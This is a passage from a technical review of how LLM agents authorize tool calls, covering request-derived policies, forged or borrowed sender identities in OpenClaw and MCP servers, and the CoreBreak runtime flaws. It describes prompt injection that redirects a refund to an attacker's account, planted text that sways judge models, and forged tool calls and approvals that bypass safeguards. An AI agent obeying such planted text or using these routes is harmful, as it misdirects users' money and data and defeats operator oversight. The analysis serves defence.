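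In another test, GPT-4o-mini acted as a live planner and proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacks. IntentFlow blocked all 17. This is encouraging, but the contracts and injection labels were again correct by design.

### ToolFence's authorization blueprint

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, avoid a fixed alias directory by recording how each argument must get its value. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model compiles the request into an authorization blueprint. For each permitted call, the blueprint lists the tool, its effect, the number of uses and a binding for every argument. An attested argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record fixed beforehand. A derived argument must match the output of a named tool in the current session, and the agent may choose a free argument itself. Dana's refund might have these bindings:

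| Argument | Binding |
|---|---|
| `order_id` | attested: 5521 |
| `account` | derived from the account field of the order lookup |
| `amount` | derived from the amount field of the order lookup |
| `note` | free |

Ordinary code checks the call, so AC-999 fails because the order lookup didn't return it. A one-use limit also stops the agent from paying the same refund twice. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success, as judged by the benchmark's own checker, from 21.2% to zero, while utility without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, removing the bindings raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

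If the blueprint omits a necessary step, a second model can permit it. Removing these permissions cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. The published prompt for this model contains the user's request and the general form of the proposed call, such as a payment whose recipient comes from the order lookup. It doesn't contain the account number or the ticket's words, although the ticket can influence which permission the agent requests.

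That indirect influence may be enough for an attacker who works over many steps. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that instructions scattered across several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then grant too much.

In another test, five of 285 unauthorized calls got through, all from one AgentDojo task. In that task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, so comparing the call with the request cannot detect the attack.

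### MetaPermit's five questions

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to describe each call. The model answers five questions from a short list of possible values: whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether the risk is high, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the arguments. Fixed policy rules turn the answers into a decision, and the system denies the call if an answer is missing or invalid.

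In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. Eve, the attacker, uses a transaction note to instruct the agent to send her the same amount. Both payments use the same tool, so the choice of tool fits Alice's request in either case. The model should mark Eve's account as unjustified, and a rule then denies the payment. The operator doesn't need a list of payees or a separate rule for refunds.

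The drawback is that the model also reads the results of earlier tool calls, including Eve's note. Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved text cannot affect the first two answers because they depend only on the request. But in the system they tested, one prompt produces all five answers and includes the tool results. They gave the model 95 malicious calls along with planted text that revealed the rules and asked for favourable answers. The answer about whether the user wanted an action changed in two cases, and the answer about clarity changed in one. Those three changes might be random variation, but using a separate model call that sees only the request would rule out any influence from the tool results.

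The risk answer changed in 16 of the 95 cases, but the answer about the arguments never changed, and MetaPermit denied every call. In the main tests, with 7,545 attacks on each of two models, no malicious call ran. Utility under attack fell from 62.8% to 53.9% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 62.4% to 50.1% with Qwen3-235B.

Even with a fixed policy, decisions aren't fully repeatable, because the model's answers vary. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for only 42% of the calls. A model that answered just "permit" or "deny" was consistent for 32%.

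### What each judging model reads

These systems differ most in whether a stranger's text can reach the model that interprets the request.

| System and step | What the model reads | Can planted text reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, first policy | request and tool list | no |
| Progent, updates | also the tool result | yes |
| Sapien, main policy | request and tool documentation | no |
| Sapien, gaps filled later | also a source the user named | yes, through that source |
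| IntentFlow, contract | request | no |
| ToolFence, blueprint | request and reviewed tool schemas | no |
| ToolFence, grants | request and the form of the call | only through what the agent asks for |
| ToolFence, review of a single call | also short excerpts from sources | yes |
| MetaPermit, five answers | also earlier tool results | yes |

Each "no" depends on the request coming from the user. But a user can paste a stranger's invoice into that request, and some software inserts a model-written summary as though the user had typed it. Untrusted data can also enter through tool descriptions, since outsiders write many of them. ToolFence therefore compiles its blueprint from descriptions the operator has reviewed, while Sapien relies on the documentation being accurate.

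### A trusted account that Dana didn't mean

The agent can propose the wrong account even when nobody has planted a ticket. Suppose the customer who placed order 5521 paid from AC-310, but an old customer profile still lists AC-275, which now belongs to a former business partner. The agent reads the profile and proposes AC-275. The tenant is correct, the shop has approved the account, and the value comes from a trusted record. An ownership check that relied on the profile would also accept AC-275.

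If Dana had typed AC-310, comparing it with AC-275 would catch the error, but she asked only for "the account on file". IntentFlow's prototype would block both numbers, because neither appears in the request and the directory has no entry for the phrase. The shop would have to add a lookup that finds the account for each order.

Sapien and ToolFence can include that lookup in the policy. Both would reject AC-275 if the model that wrote the policy chose the order record as the source, and accept it if the model chose the profile. Sapien can also require the account to come from the lookup of order 5521. ToolFence checks whether the value appeared in the named tool's output during the session, so an account from another order could pass if the agent was allowed to look up that order too. With MetaPermit, the result depends on whether the model accepts AC-275 as a reasonable reading of Dana's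 words.

None of these designs helps if an attacker has changed the number in the order record to AC-999. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in AuthGraph. Showing Dana the number before the payment goes out would help only if she knew the correct one.

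## When the caller's identity can be forged or borrowed

All four positions depend on the software identifying the sender correctly. Suppose the shop lets its staff reach the refund agent through a chat app, and a stranger sends a message that the software attributes to Dana. The stranger doesn't need to plant a ticket, because the software treats the message as Dana's own request. The runtime fills in Dana's tenant, a provenance check accepts every value in the message as user input, and a request-derived policy permits the requested action. A list of approved accounts still limits where the money can go, but the stranger may be a customer whose account is on it.

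A stranger can forge an identity by sending a message that appears to come from someone else, or borrow one by calling a service that someone else has already authorized. OpenClaw, an agent people reach through chat services, has a long public record of forged identities. Borrowed identities are a common problem with MCP servers, which connect agents to their tools.

### Sender allowlists in OpenClaw

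OpenClaw can run shell commands, edit files and control a browser, so it matters who may send it messages. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how it handles incoming messages. Each chat platform has an adapter, a piece of code that receives its messages. The adapter checks the sender against a list called `allowFrom`, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to a central gateway, which queues it for the agent.

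Chat platforms usually attach both an ID and a name to each message. The platform assigns the ID, which stays the same for the life of the account, while users can change their display names. On Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw accepted a match on either. In simplified form:

```typescript
if (allowFrom.includes(senderId))   return { allowed: true };
if (allowFrom.includes(senderName)) return { allowed: true };  // the sender can change this
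return { allowed: false };
```

If the operator had listed `alice`, any user who changed their display name to "alice" could reach the agent. The fix deletes the line that compares names. It also removes "name" from the match types the function can report, so code that still relies on name matches fails the type check. The fault survived several releases because the tests checked whether name matching worked but not whether it was safe.

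OpenClaw's developers had a similar test for the behavior behind the Telegram username flaw. It required the agent to accept a listed username in a group chat, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. According to OSV, the repaired version also warns operators about old username entries and provides a command that tries to convert them to numeric IDs. The command looks up the account that currently holds each username. If a username has already moved to another account, the command would list the new holder's ID and make the impostor's access permanent. Operators should therefore confirm each converted ID with the person they meant to list.

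### Name collisions and conversation IDs

Some identifiers can match the wrong person even if nobody changes a name. Matrix is a network of independently run servers, so a full Matrix ID includes both a user and a server, such as `@alice:trusted.example`. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a Matrix allowlist bypass via displayName and cross-homeserver localpart matching* (2026) describes how OpenClaw dropped the server before comparing names, so an allowlist entry for `alice` matched a user called alice on any server, including one run by an attacker. OpenClaw's Matrix adapter also accepted display names.

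On Discord, OpenClaw simplified each name before comparing it with the allowlist, so two different names could match (GitLab Advisory Database, *OpenClaw has a Discord allowFrom slug-collision authorization bypass*, 2026). On Feishu, a workplace chat app, a matching display name was enough (GitLab Advisory Database, *OpenClaw has a Feishu allowFrom authorization bypass via display-name collision*, 2026). The same was true on Slack, where an attacker needed only an ordinary workspace account and a listed name to copy (SecureLayer7, *OpenClaw Slack allowFrom Authentication Bypass via Mutable Display Names*). The official advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026), tells operators to list Slack's stable user IDs instead.

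A stable ID can also identify the wrong thing. OpenClaw's `commands.allowFrom` is a separate list of people who may give the agent special commands. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) traces a fault to a field that holds the sender's ID in a direct message but the conversation's ID in a group. If an operator had put a channel's ID on the list, everyone in that channel could give those commands. The repaired code uses that field only when the sender fields are empty and the value doesn't look like a conversation ID.

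Matrix and Discord appear twice in the table below. CVE's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Display Names in Matrix allowFrom* (2026) and CVE's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) report display-name matching in adapters that the developers had already fixed once.

| Where | What OpenClaw matched | Advisory date | Affected versions | Fix or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
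| Matrix | display name, or user without server | 17 February 2026 | 2026.1.14-1 to before 2026.2.2 | upgrade; list full IDs only |
| Telegram | username | 18 February 2026 | up to 2026.2.13 | numeric IDs only |
| Discord | simplified name or tag | 3 March 2026 | before 2026.2.22 | IDs preferred, names still accepted |
| Feishu | display name | 3 March 2026 | before 2026.2.22 | upgrade |
| Command list | conversation ID | 3 March 2026 | up to 2026.2.22-2 | sender fields only |
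| Matrix | display name | 11 June 2026 | before 2026.5.7 | upgrade |
| Discord | display name | 16 June 2026 | before 2026.5.7 | upgrade |
| Slack | display name | 2 July 2026 | before 2026.5.3 | IDs by default |

### Why the flaw kept coming back

Researchers and users filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and 119 of them concerned the chat adapters. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 35 adapter advisories from a February snapshot in detail. They attribute 13 allowlist bypasses, on platforms including Telegram, Discord, Matrix and Google Chat, to developers basing authorization decisions on an identity that the sender can change.

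They argue that the flaw recurred because developers wrote each adapter separately, following its platform's conventions, with no shared code for identifying a sender. Fixing the Telegram function therefore left the Slack function unchanged. Slack's adapter kept matching display names until version 2026.5.3, as did the adapter for Zalo, another chat app, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Zalo allowFrom could bind to mutable display names*.

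They propose a single function, audited once, that every adapter must use to identify senders. They say it would have prevented all 13 bypasses. It would certainly have helped, but the Discord adapter's history shows that shared code isn't enough. PT Security's *PT-2026-25425* records that the earlier Discord fix added warnings and used IDs where it could find them, but kept name entries working for compatibility. The later advisory followed after about three and a half months. A shared function with the same compromise would have carried the flaw to every platform at once.

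The Slack fix is stricter, accepting only IDs unless the operator turns on a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. Existing users can keep their old lists if they accept the risk of turning it on.

"One root cause" is also slightly too broad, because the Discord collision and the missing Matrix server would be faults even if nobody could change a name. In both cases, the software had discarded the part of the identifier that made it unique.

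Users and developers also report access-control failures. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) classified 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security, and these failures were among the most common weaknesses. The study did not test whether each reported weakness was exploitable.

### Real IDs in forged messages

Even a permanent numeric ID can't show who sent a message if anyone can write that ID into a fake one. Some platforms deliver messages by webhook, sending each one to a web address belonging to the agent. According to the GitLab Advisory Database, OpenClaw's Telegram webhook accepted messages without checking their origin if the operator hadn't set a secret. Anyone who could reach the address could then submit a message with an approved person's numeric ID. Telegram webhooks are off by default, which limited the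 exposure.

The adapter for BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, treated any connection from its own machine as genuine. Many operators run a proxy on that machine to forward outside traffic to the agent, so the adapter also accepted messages from strangers.

Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories of this kind. The usual fix is to check a code that the platform computes from the message and a shared secret, and to make no exception for proxies or local connections. For Twilio, a telephone service, the exception had been a documented option described as "less secure".

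### Borrowed authorization in MCP

Suppose the shop connects its payment service to an MCP server, and a manager signs in once to authorize the server, which stores the authorization. Another program on the network then calls the server's refund tool. If the server doesn't check who is calling, it sends the manager's valid credential to the payment service, which issues the refund even though nobody stole the credential or impersonated the manager.

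*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* calls this caller identity confusion. It attributes the problem to how developers build servers, since MCP lets a server reuse an authorization without specifying which callers may benefit from it. For example, some servers sign in to Slack with a powerful token when they start, then let any caller read or post messages with it.

The paper introduces MCPAuthChecker, a program that looks for this fault in a server's code. It works in three phases:

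1. It finds the points where an incoming request starts to run a tool. This is difficult because servers register and select their tools in many different ways.
2. It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as writing a file or running a command, and looks for an authorization check that applies to the current call and caller.
3. Where the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, it starts the server, calls the tool and records whether the call succeeds.

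MCPAuthChecker flagged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure. The paper's breakdown lists 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those, the program flagged about 53% of the servers it classified. In a manual validation, it missed 8–10% of the authorization it should have detected, so it may have flagged some servers that do have proper checks.

Adding up the paper's categories gives 1,279 servers with no authorization check on some tools, 1,639 that checked while running but relied on information held in memory or on incomplete checks, and 242 that checked once and stored the result. Some servers belong to more than one group. Authorizing once and reusing the result was the least common of these problems.

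The 46.4% does not measure how many servers a stranger could attack, because an attacker has to be able to send requests to the server, and many MCP servers run on one person's computer. A missing caller check matters much less there than on a server shared by a company. In either case, the remedy is to tie the stored authorization to the caller who obtained it and to check it on every call.

### Authentication on remote servers

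Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied servers that strangers can reach. They collected 28,715 candidates from search engines for internet-connected devices, contacted each one, and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
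| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, to anyone who connected. A fixed key keeps strangers out, but if several people share it, the server can't tell them apart.

OAuth can identify individual users, though many servers implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. They found that 96.6% had flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself without manual setup. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. For example, an attacker might persuade a user to open a crafted sign-in link that sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's address. The server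 would then treat the attacker as that user. Servers can prevent this by sending codes only to addresses they have good reason to trust. Another protection, PKCE, requires the program that started the sign-in to present a one-time secret, so a code intercepted without that secret is useless.

The 119 servers are not a fair sample of the 2,428 that use OAuth. All of them support dynamic registration, and Zhou and colleagues had to exclude 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls. Those excluded servers are probably better protected than most. The finding that 40.55% of servers had no authentication comes from a much larger group. Some of them may lack it because MCP's first specification, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. OAuth became the required framework only in March 2025.

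### Metadata envelopes

Once an adapter has identified the sender, the software has to pass that identity on. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes how a healthcare technology company does this for nine OpenClaw agents. The framework wraps every incoming message in a trusted metadata envelope, which contains the sender's identity, the channel, the time and routing information. It labels display names, quoted messages and tool output as untrusted, and instructs the model to identify senders only from the envelope. The design responds to a security test in which someone changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and took over the agent through a new channel.

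An envelope gives strong protection when ordinary code reads it. A message cannot change a field that the framework fills in, just as it cannot change a tenant taken from the session. Code can therefore compare the sender's ID with the list of people who may issue refunds.

The protection is much weaker when the model reads the envelope and decides whom to obey. The envelope is more text in the model's prompt, and a message can include a convincing imitation of it or a story about why the owner is writing from a different account. Maiti describes the envelope as cryptographically structured, but a model can't verify a signature by reading it. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the company's four layers of defence because the other three restrict the agent's computer, credentials and network connections without relying on the model's judgment. In the company's tests, the agent followed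 planted instructions less often when untrusted text was labelled, but Maiti gives no rates.

An envelope can also be wrong from the start. If the adapter accepts an impostor's display name as proof of identity, the framework will put the wrong identity in the trusted field, and code that reads the field correctly will still authorize the impostor.

### Labels on other agents

Agents also receive messages from each other. The GitLab Advisory Database lists a flaw in which OpenClaw stored messages sent between its sessions with the role "user" and no record of their origin. The receiving model could then mistake another agent's text for the user's instruction.

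Labels can also affect which agent gets permission to act. In some systems, the model in charge of a task, called the orchestrator, reads a list describing each subagent and then divides the work among them. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) introduces TRUSTFORK, a benchmark that measures how much those descriptions matter. Each of its 1,890 tasks has four subagents, one of which has a harmful goal. The list may contain true or false claims about which model a subagent uses, how powerful it is, or whether it is from the orchestrator's model family.

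The orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the paper's worked examples change the set of subagents along with the label. When another subagent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and agent software.

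Mao and colleagues then tried hiding the labels and, separately, proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. The table gives their end-of-task harm scores with the model MiniMax-M3, where higher is worse.

| Agent software | Labels shown | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

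Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three systems, though only slightly in OpenClaw. A genuine label shows which model a subagent runs on, but that model may still have read a poisoned file or received a harmful goal. Mao and colleagues prefer to hide the labels, which improved results in 20 of their 24 comparisons. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three systems, so hiding labels is at best a partial defence. Code should set each subagent's permissions according to its task and keep verified identities for logging and access checks.

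### A rule for identifiers

Before using an identifier to authorize anyone, software should require four things of it:

- **Immutable:** neither the sender nor anyone else can change it or take it over.
- **Issued by the platform:** the sender did not choose it.
- **Fully qualified:** it includes the platform and the server or workspace within which it is unique.
- **Verified on arrival:** the software has confirmed that the message carrying it came from the platform.

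A conversation's ID can meet all four conditions, so the software must also take the value from the field that identifies the sender. In outline:

```python
def sender_key(event, platform):
    if not platform.verify(event):      # signature or shared secret
        raise Refused
    if not event.sender_id:             # never fall back to a name
        raise Refused
    return (platform.name, event.workspace, event.sender_id)

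def may_use_agent(event, platform, allowlist):
    return sender_key(event, platform) in allowlist
```

Every adapter should call this function, and the software should require the same format for every entry in the list when it loads. An operator who enters `dana` would get an error immediately and have to supply the platform, the shop's workspace and Dana's user ID. The settings page can still show her name beside the ID, as long as no code compares the name. An MCP server can follow the same rule by deriving the key from a verified token on every call and storing each authorization under that key.

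The rule establishes which account sent a message. If someone else sends a message from Dana's unlocked phone, every condition still holds, so a large refund may justify asking the sender to sign in again.

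## How many arguments and routes the rules cover

A rule protects only the arguments it recognises in the calls that reach it. In IntentFlow's benchmark, Ameur and colleagues' intent-only check let 74 of 200 attacks through. All 74 changed fields that the check did not inspect, such as attachments or database queries.

Two kinds of coverage describe such gaps. Argument coverage is the share of authority-bearing arguments that a system classifies correctly. If $A$ is the set of authority-bearing arguments in an agent's tools and $\hat{A}$ is the set that the system treats as authority-bearing, then

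$$C_{\text{arg}} = \frac{|A \cap \hat{A}|}{|A|}.$$

The tools in the benchmark have five authority-bearing arguments, and the intent-only check covered all but the attachment, so its argument coverage was 80%.

Route coverage is the share of execution routes (the paths by which a call can reach a tool) that pass through the check. A high share can be misleading because attackers choose their route. A system that checks nine routes out of ten may give no protection against an attacker who knows the tenth.

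### Inferring roles from a schema

PACT's automatic pipeline drafts a contract for each tool from the names, types and descriptions in its schema. Fixed rules handle the obvious cases, labeling arguments called `recipient`, `url`, `path` or `account` as targets, `password` as a credential, and `body` or `summary` as content. In Dana's refund, the rules would correctly label `account` as a target, but they would probably label `order_id` as a selector. Selectors have no single trust requirement, so the rules alone wouldn't settle whether a ticket may supply the order number.

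The pipeline also has to infer where each value came from. It first looks for an exact match with user input, a framework constant or an earlier tool result, then for a transformation it can confidently recognise. If both searches fail, it gives authority-bearing arguments a low trust level and uses a language model to guess the origin of other arguments.

Fan and colleagues used this pipeline to write 74 contracts for their AgentDojo runs. On 20 real MCP tools, its accuracy was 87.1% for roles and 77.4% for origins. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get both right for about 67% of arguments. Many of the errors don't harm security, since wrong roles in the AgentDojo runs mostly blocked legitimate calls. Giving a tool's output too much trust was more dangerous, because a value with too high a trust label passes the check.

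IntentFlow's role inference makes errors in the unsafe direction. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, it had a macro F1 of 72%, a score that is averaged across roles and penalizes both misses and false alarms. IntentFlow missed 25.9% of authority-bearing roles, so its argument coverage was 74.1%. PACT's 87.1% isn't directly comparable, because that figure counts every role and doesn't distinguish missed targets from content fields that the pipeline treated too strictly.

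Tool descriptions contain little information that either system can use. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP projects. Only 7.00% of the tool descriptions mentioned any security restriction, and about 65% stated only the tool's basic function. Of the parameter descriptions, 1.83% mentioned security and 9.70% were empty.

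A tool's description is also a poor basis for deciding how much to trust its output. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) compared predictions made from descriptions alone with the tools' source code, and found that implementations fitting the same description can return considerably different output. One tool might reduce a web page to a count or a status code, while another returns the page's text.

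### What a missed role costs

IntentFlow applies its strict check only to arguments marked as authority-bearing. Content fields, such as Dana's `note`, may take values from documents. If the classifier mistakenly marks `account` as content, `account` may also take its value, AC-999, from a document. The strict check never runs, so nothing alerts the shop.

Dana's original tool has three authority-bearing arguments: `tenant_id`, `order_id` and `account`. Suppose the classifier misses each with probability 0.259, and that a miss on one argument doesn't make a miss on another more or less likely. The chance that it misses at least one is

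$$1 - (1 - 0.259)^3 \approx 0.593.$$

About 60% of tools like Dana's would then have a gap. Taking the tenant from the session leaves two arguments to classify and lowers the chance of a gap to about 45%.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a badly documented tool may lead the classifier to miss several arguments at once. Without that assumption, the chance of missing at least one of three arguments could be anywhere from 25.9%, if the misses always coincide, to 77.7%, if they never do. For an attack to succeed, planted text must still lead the model to put a bad value in a missed argument. But Ameur and colleagues have never run IntentFlow end to end with inferred roles, so its 12.0% attack success rate doesn't include the effect of these misses.

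Fan and colleagues measured the effect on PACT by deliberately corrupting its role labels in controlled scenarios, with its other policies still on:

| Role labels | Utility | Security |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 100% |
| 10% wrong at random | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 20% wrong at random | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| 50% wrong at random | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Every target marked as content | 100% | 40% |
| Every content field marked as a target | 40% | 100% |

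Random errors do moderate damage. Errors in real deployments are likely to be more systematic, because a rule that misclassifies an argument by its name will do so in every tool that uses that name. The last two rows show that marking a target as content reduces security, while marking content as a target reduces the number of completed tasks.

### Queries, filters, paths and IDs

Some names have no fixed role, so even a perfect rule about names would get them wrong. Fan and colleagues give four examples:

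| Argument | Possible roles | How PACT handles it |
|---|---|---|
| `query` | content in a search, command in a database change | decides per tool, and fails closed if the query can change data |
| `filter` | selector or content | needs context from the schema |
| `path` | target or ordinary text | treats it as a target in file operations |
| `id` | selector or trusted handle | keeps the origin of the tool that produced it |

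A database query is the hardest of these because a single string contains both the operation and the records it applies to. IntentFlow treats the query as a selector and parses it into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts. It then blocks queries that change data or the database's structure, combine results from separate queries, or contain more than one statement. In tests, 24 of 34 query attacks succeeded without these checks, and none succeeded with them. A single read-only query can still return every customer's records, so the database account should also be unable to read other tenants' data.

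Filters cause a similar problem in tools that act on many records. In a hypothetical `cancel_orders(filter)`, the filter looks like a search term but determines which orders the agent cancels, so it needs the same protection as an order number. An empty filter might select every order. A tool that accepts a list of order numbers would be safer, because ordinary code can check each one.

### Text that a later program parses

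A field that looks like content in the schema can also be executed as a command later. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes an MCP tool for drawing charts whose server evaluated the chart specification, one of the tool's arguments, as program code, so anyone who could influence the chart could run code on the server. The fix for this class of flaw is to read the specification with a parser that can only produce data.

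AWS's toolkit for its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, had a similar flaw in how it handled package names. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a helper for installing Python packages built a shell command from the name and relied on an incomplete list of forbidden characters. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust bypassed that too. Version 1.18.1 fixes the second flaw, which AWS describes in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026).

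The commands ran inside a sandbox, and its isolation held. They could expose AWS credentials only if the operator had given the sandbox a role with permissions. AWS now advises customers not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the helper. In PACT's terms, the package name is a command, although a classifier would not infer this from its name or type.

Dana's `note` is harmless only if every later program treats it as text. If the shop's accounting software scanned refund notes for a replacement account number, whoever wrote the note could redirect the money. An argument's role therefore depends on all the software that reads it, but the tool's schema describes only the first program that does.

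### Dangerous calls with trusted arguments

Rules that check every argument can still miss an attack on the choice of tool. Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool called `pause_all_refunds()`, which takes no arguments. A planted ticket could lead the model to call it, and an argument check would have nothing to inspect. The check would also find nothing wrong with a call if every argument were a constant from the framework or a value Dana typed.

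IntentFlow's guarantee, like PACT's, doesn't cover these attacks. Stopping them requires either checking the decision to make the call, as FIDES does, or using a policy that excludes tools the request doesn't need. A tool with no arguments should have its own rule, because an operator who reviews only arguments will miss it.

### Routes around the check

A rule that classifies every argument correctly still can't stop a call that bypasses it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes a gate that runs a high-risk call only if it carries a valid signed token. Three of the four models tested attempted the forbidden call in at least 99.4% of trials, and the gate refused every one. This result follows from the gate's design, but only if every call passes through the gate, a classical requirement known as complete mediation. The test therefore shows little about whether calls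 in a real product could bypass the gate.

Amazon Quick, an AWS business intelligence service with AI agents, had a route that its access rules did not cover. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) reports that administrators could bar people in their company from using chat agents, but only the user interface enforced the ban. Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, found that a request sent directly to the service behind the interface still got an answer. AWS completed a fix on 12 March 2026, eight days after Fog Security reported the problem. Kao saw no access to other customers' data, and AWS rated the severity as "none". Fog Security disputes the rating, reasonably, since the ban was the only control administrators had over this feature.

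### CoreBreak

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a more serious set of gaps, called CoreBreak, at the Black Hat security conference. Normally, a model proposes a tool call and the runtime executes it. Software from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data formatted like a model's tool call, or like an approval for one, without checking where it came from (The Hacker News, 2026). In several cases the model never ran, so safeguards in its prompt or output filters had no effect.

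The flaws differed considerably in what an attacker needed:

| Software | Condition for an attack | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore harness | a signed-in caller of the service's API | the service rejects tool calls supplied by the caller |
| Google ADK for Python, tool confirmations | ability to alter the session's history | version 2.5.0 matches each approval to the original call |
| Google ADK for Python, resumable mode | ability to submit function calls as user events | version 2.5.0 rejects function calls in user messages |
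| Vercel harnesses for Codex and OpenCode | untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox | versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 require a one-time authorization for the exact call |

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) states that the AgentCore flaw affected the service until 31 July 2026 and that customers don't need to do anything. An attacker could reach only the tools the operator had configured. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

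Google's ADK lets a developer hold a sensitive call until a person approves it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, ADK did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the approved arguments matched the original call. A forged approval could therefore run a tool that nobody had approved. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3. In any defence that sends doubtful calls to a person, the person's answer is also data that the runtime has to verify. The resumable-mode flaw affected only a newer feature that is off by default.

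Vercel's two flaws each scored 6.3, largely because the attacker needed code inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious dependency. The relay between the sandbox and the host trusted any process that appeared to be running an approved helper script. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the repaired version, which accepts a request only if its tool name and input match a call the software observed from the model. The record's description names the OpenCode package, but the record concerns the Codex one, so operators should update both.

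The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited these flaws before the fixes. The fixes are also narrower than per-call authorization, since they establish only that a model proposed a call or that an approval belongs to that call. A model that has read the planted ticket can still propose a refund to AC-999. Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that other frameworks also lack a default hook to check argument values just before execution.

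That step still works against a flaw like CoreBreak if the function that runs `issue_refund` checks the account, because the function then rejects AC-999 however the call arrived. If the shop instead checks the account in code that reads the model's reply, a call that didn't come from the model skips the check.

### The dispute over Strands

Strands is an open-source framework from AWS, and the researchers say the AgentCore harness is built on it. Its Python version has a similar shortcut that can run a tool call found in the message history without calling the model. AWS's fix to the managed service doesn't change Strands. A contributor proposed removing the shortcut in April 2026, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted, and The Hacker News confirmed that the code was still there on 5 August.

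According to the researchers, AWS told them that the behaviour is the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, and it changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* says that an agent treats its history as trusted input and that developers should build it from their own application's records. The page advises developers who must accept history that a caller can influence to remove tool calls from the end of it first, but warns that forged tool results can still mislead the model.

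AWS is right that the shortcut alone doesn't make an application vulnerable, since an outsider must also be able to influence the stored or submitted history. But the code already has a narrower mechanism for resuming a call that the agent itself saved before an interruption, which weakens the case for keeping the broad one on by default. That default is safe only for developers who have read a particular page, so it will probably leave some other developers' applications vulnerable.

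The decision also makes the problem hard to find because, as Wysopal points out in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, dependency scanners have no patched version to look for. A scanner can report that an application uses Strands, but it can't determine whether the application passes a stranger's messages into the history. Someone has to trace that route by hand. Wysopal co-founded Veracode, which sells application security tools, but his point follows from how dependency scanners work.

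### Declared roles and strict defaults

Declaring roles by hand is more reliable than inferring them, and the available evidence suggests it takes little time. In a seven-day trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, or five minutes per tool. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. The trial was small, but five minutes is short compared with the time needed to write and test a tool.

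Declarations can be wrong too, and even the formally verified core that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built depends on them being correct. They can also go out of date when the maker of an outside tool adds an argument or changes what an existing one does. A system should therefore tie each declaration to a specific schema version and require a new review when the schema changes.

Inference is still useful if it can only make the rules stricter. It could flag a field that is declared as content but looks like a destination, while only a person could move a field from target to content. Any undeclared argument would count as authority-bearing. Given the results with corrupted labels, most mistakes would then prevent tasks from being completed instead of letting a stranger choose the account.

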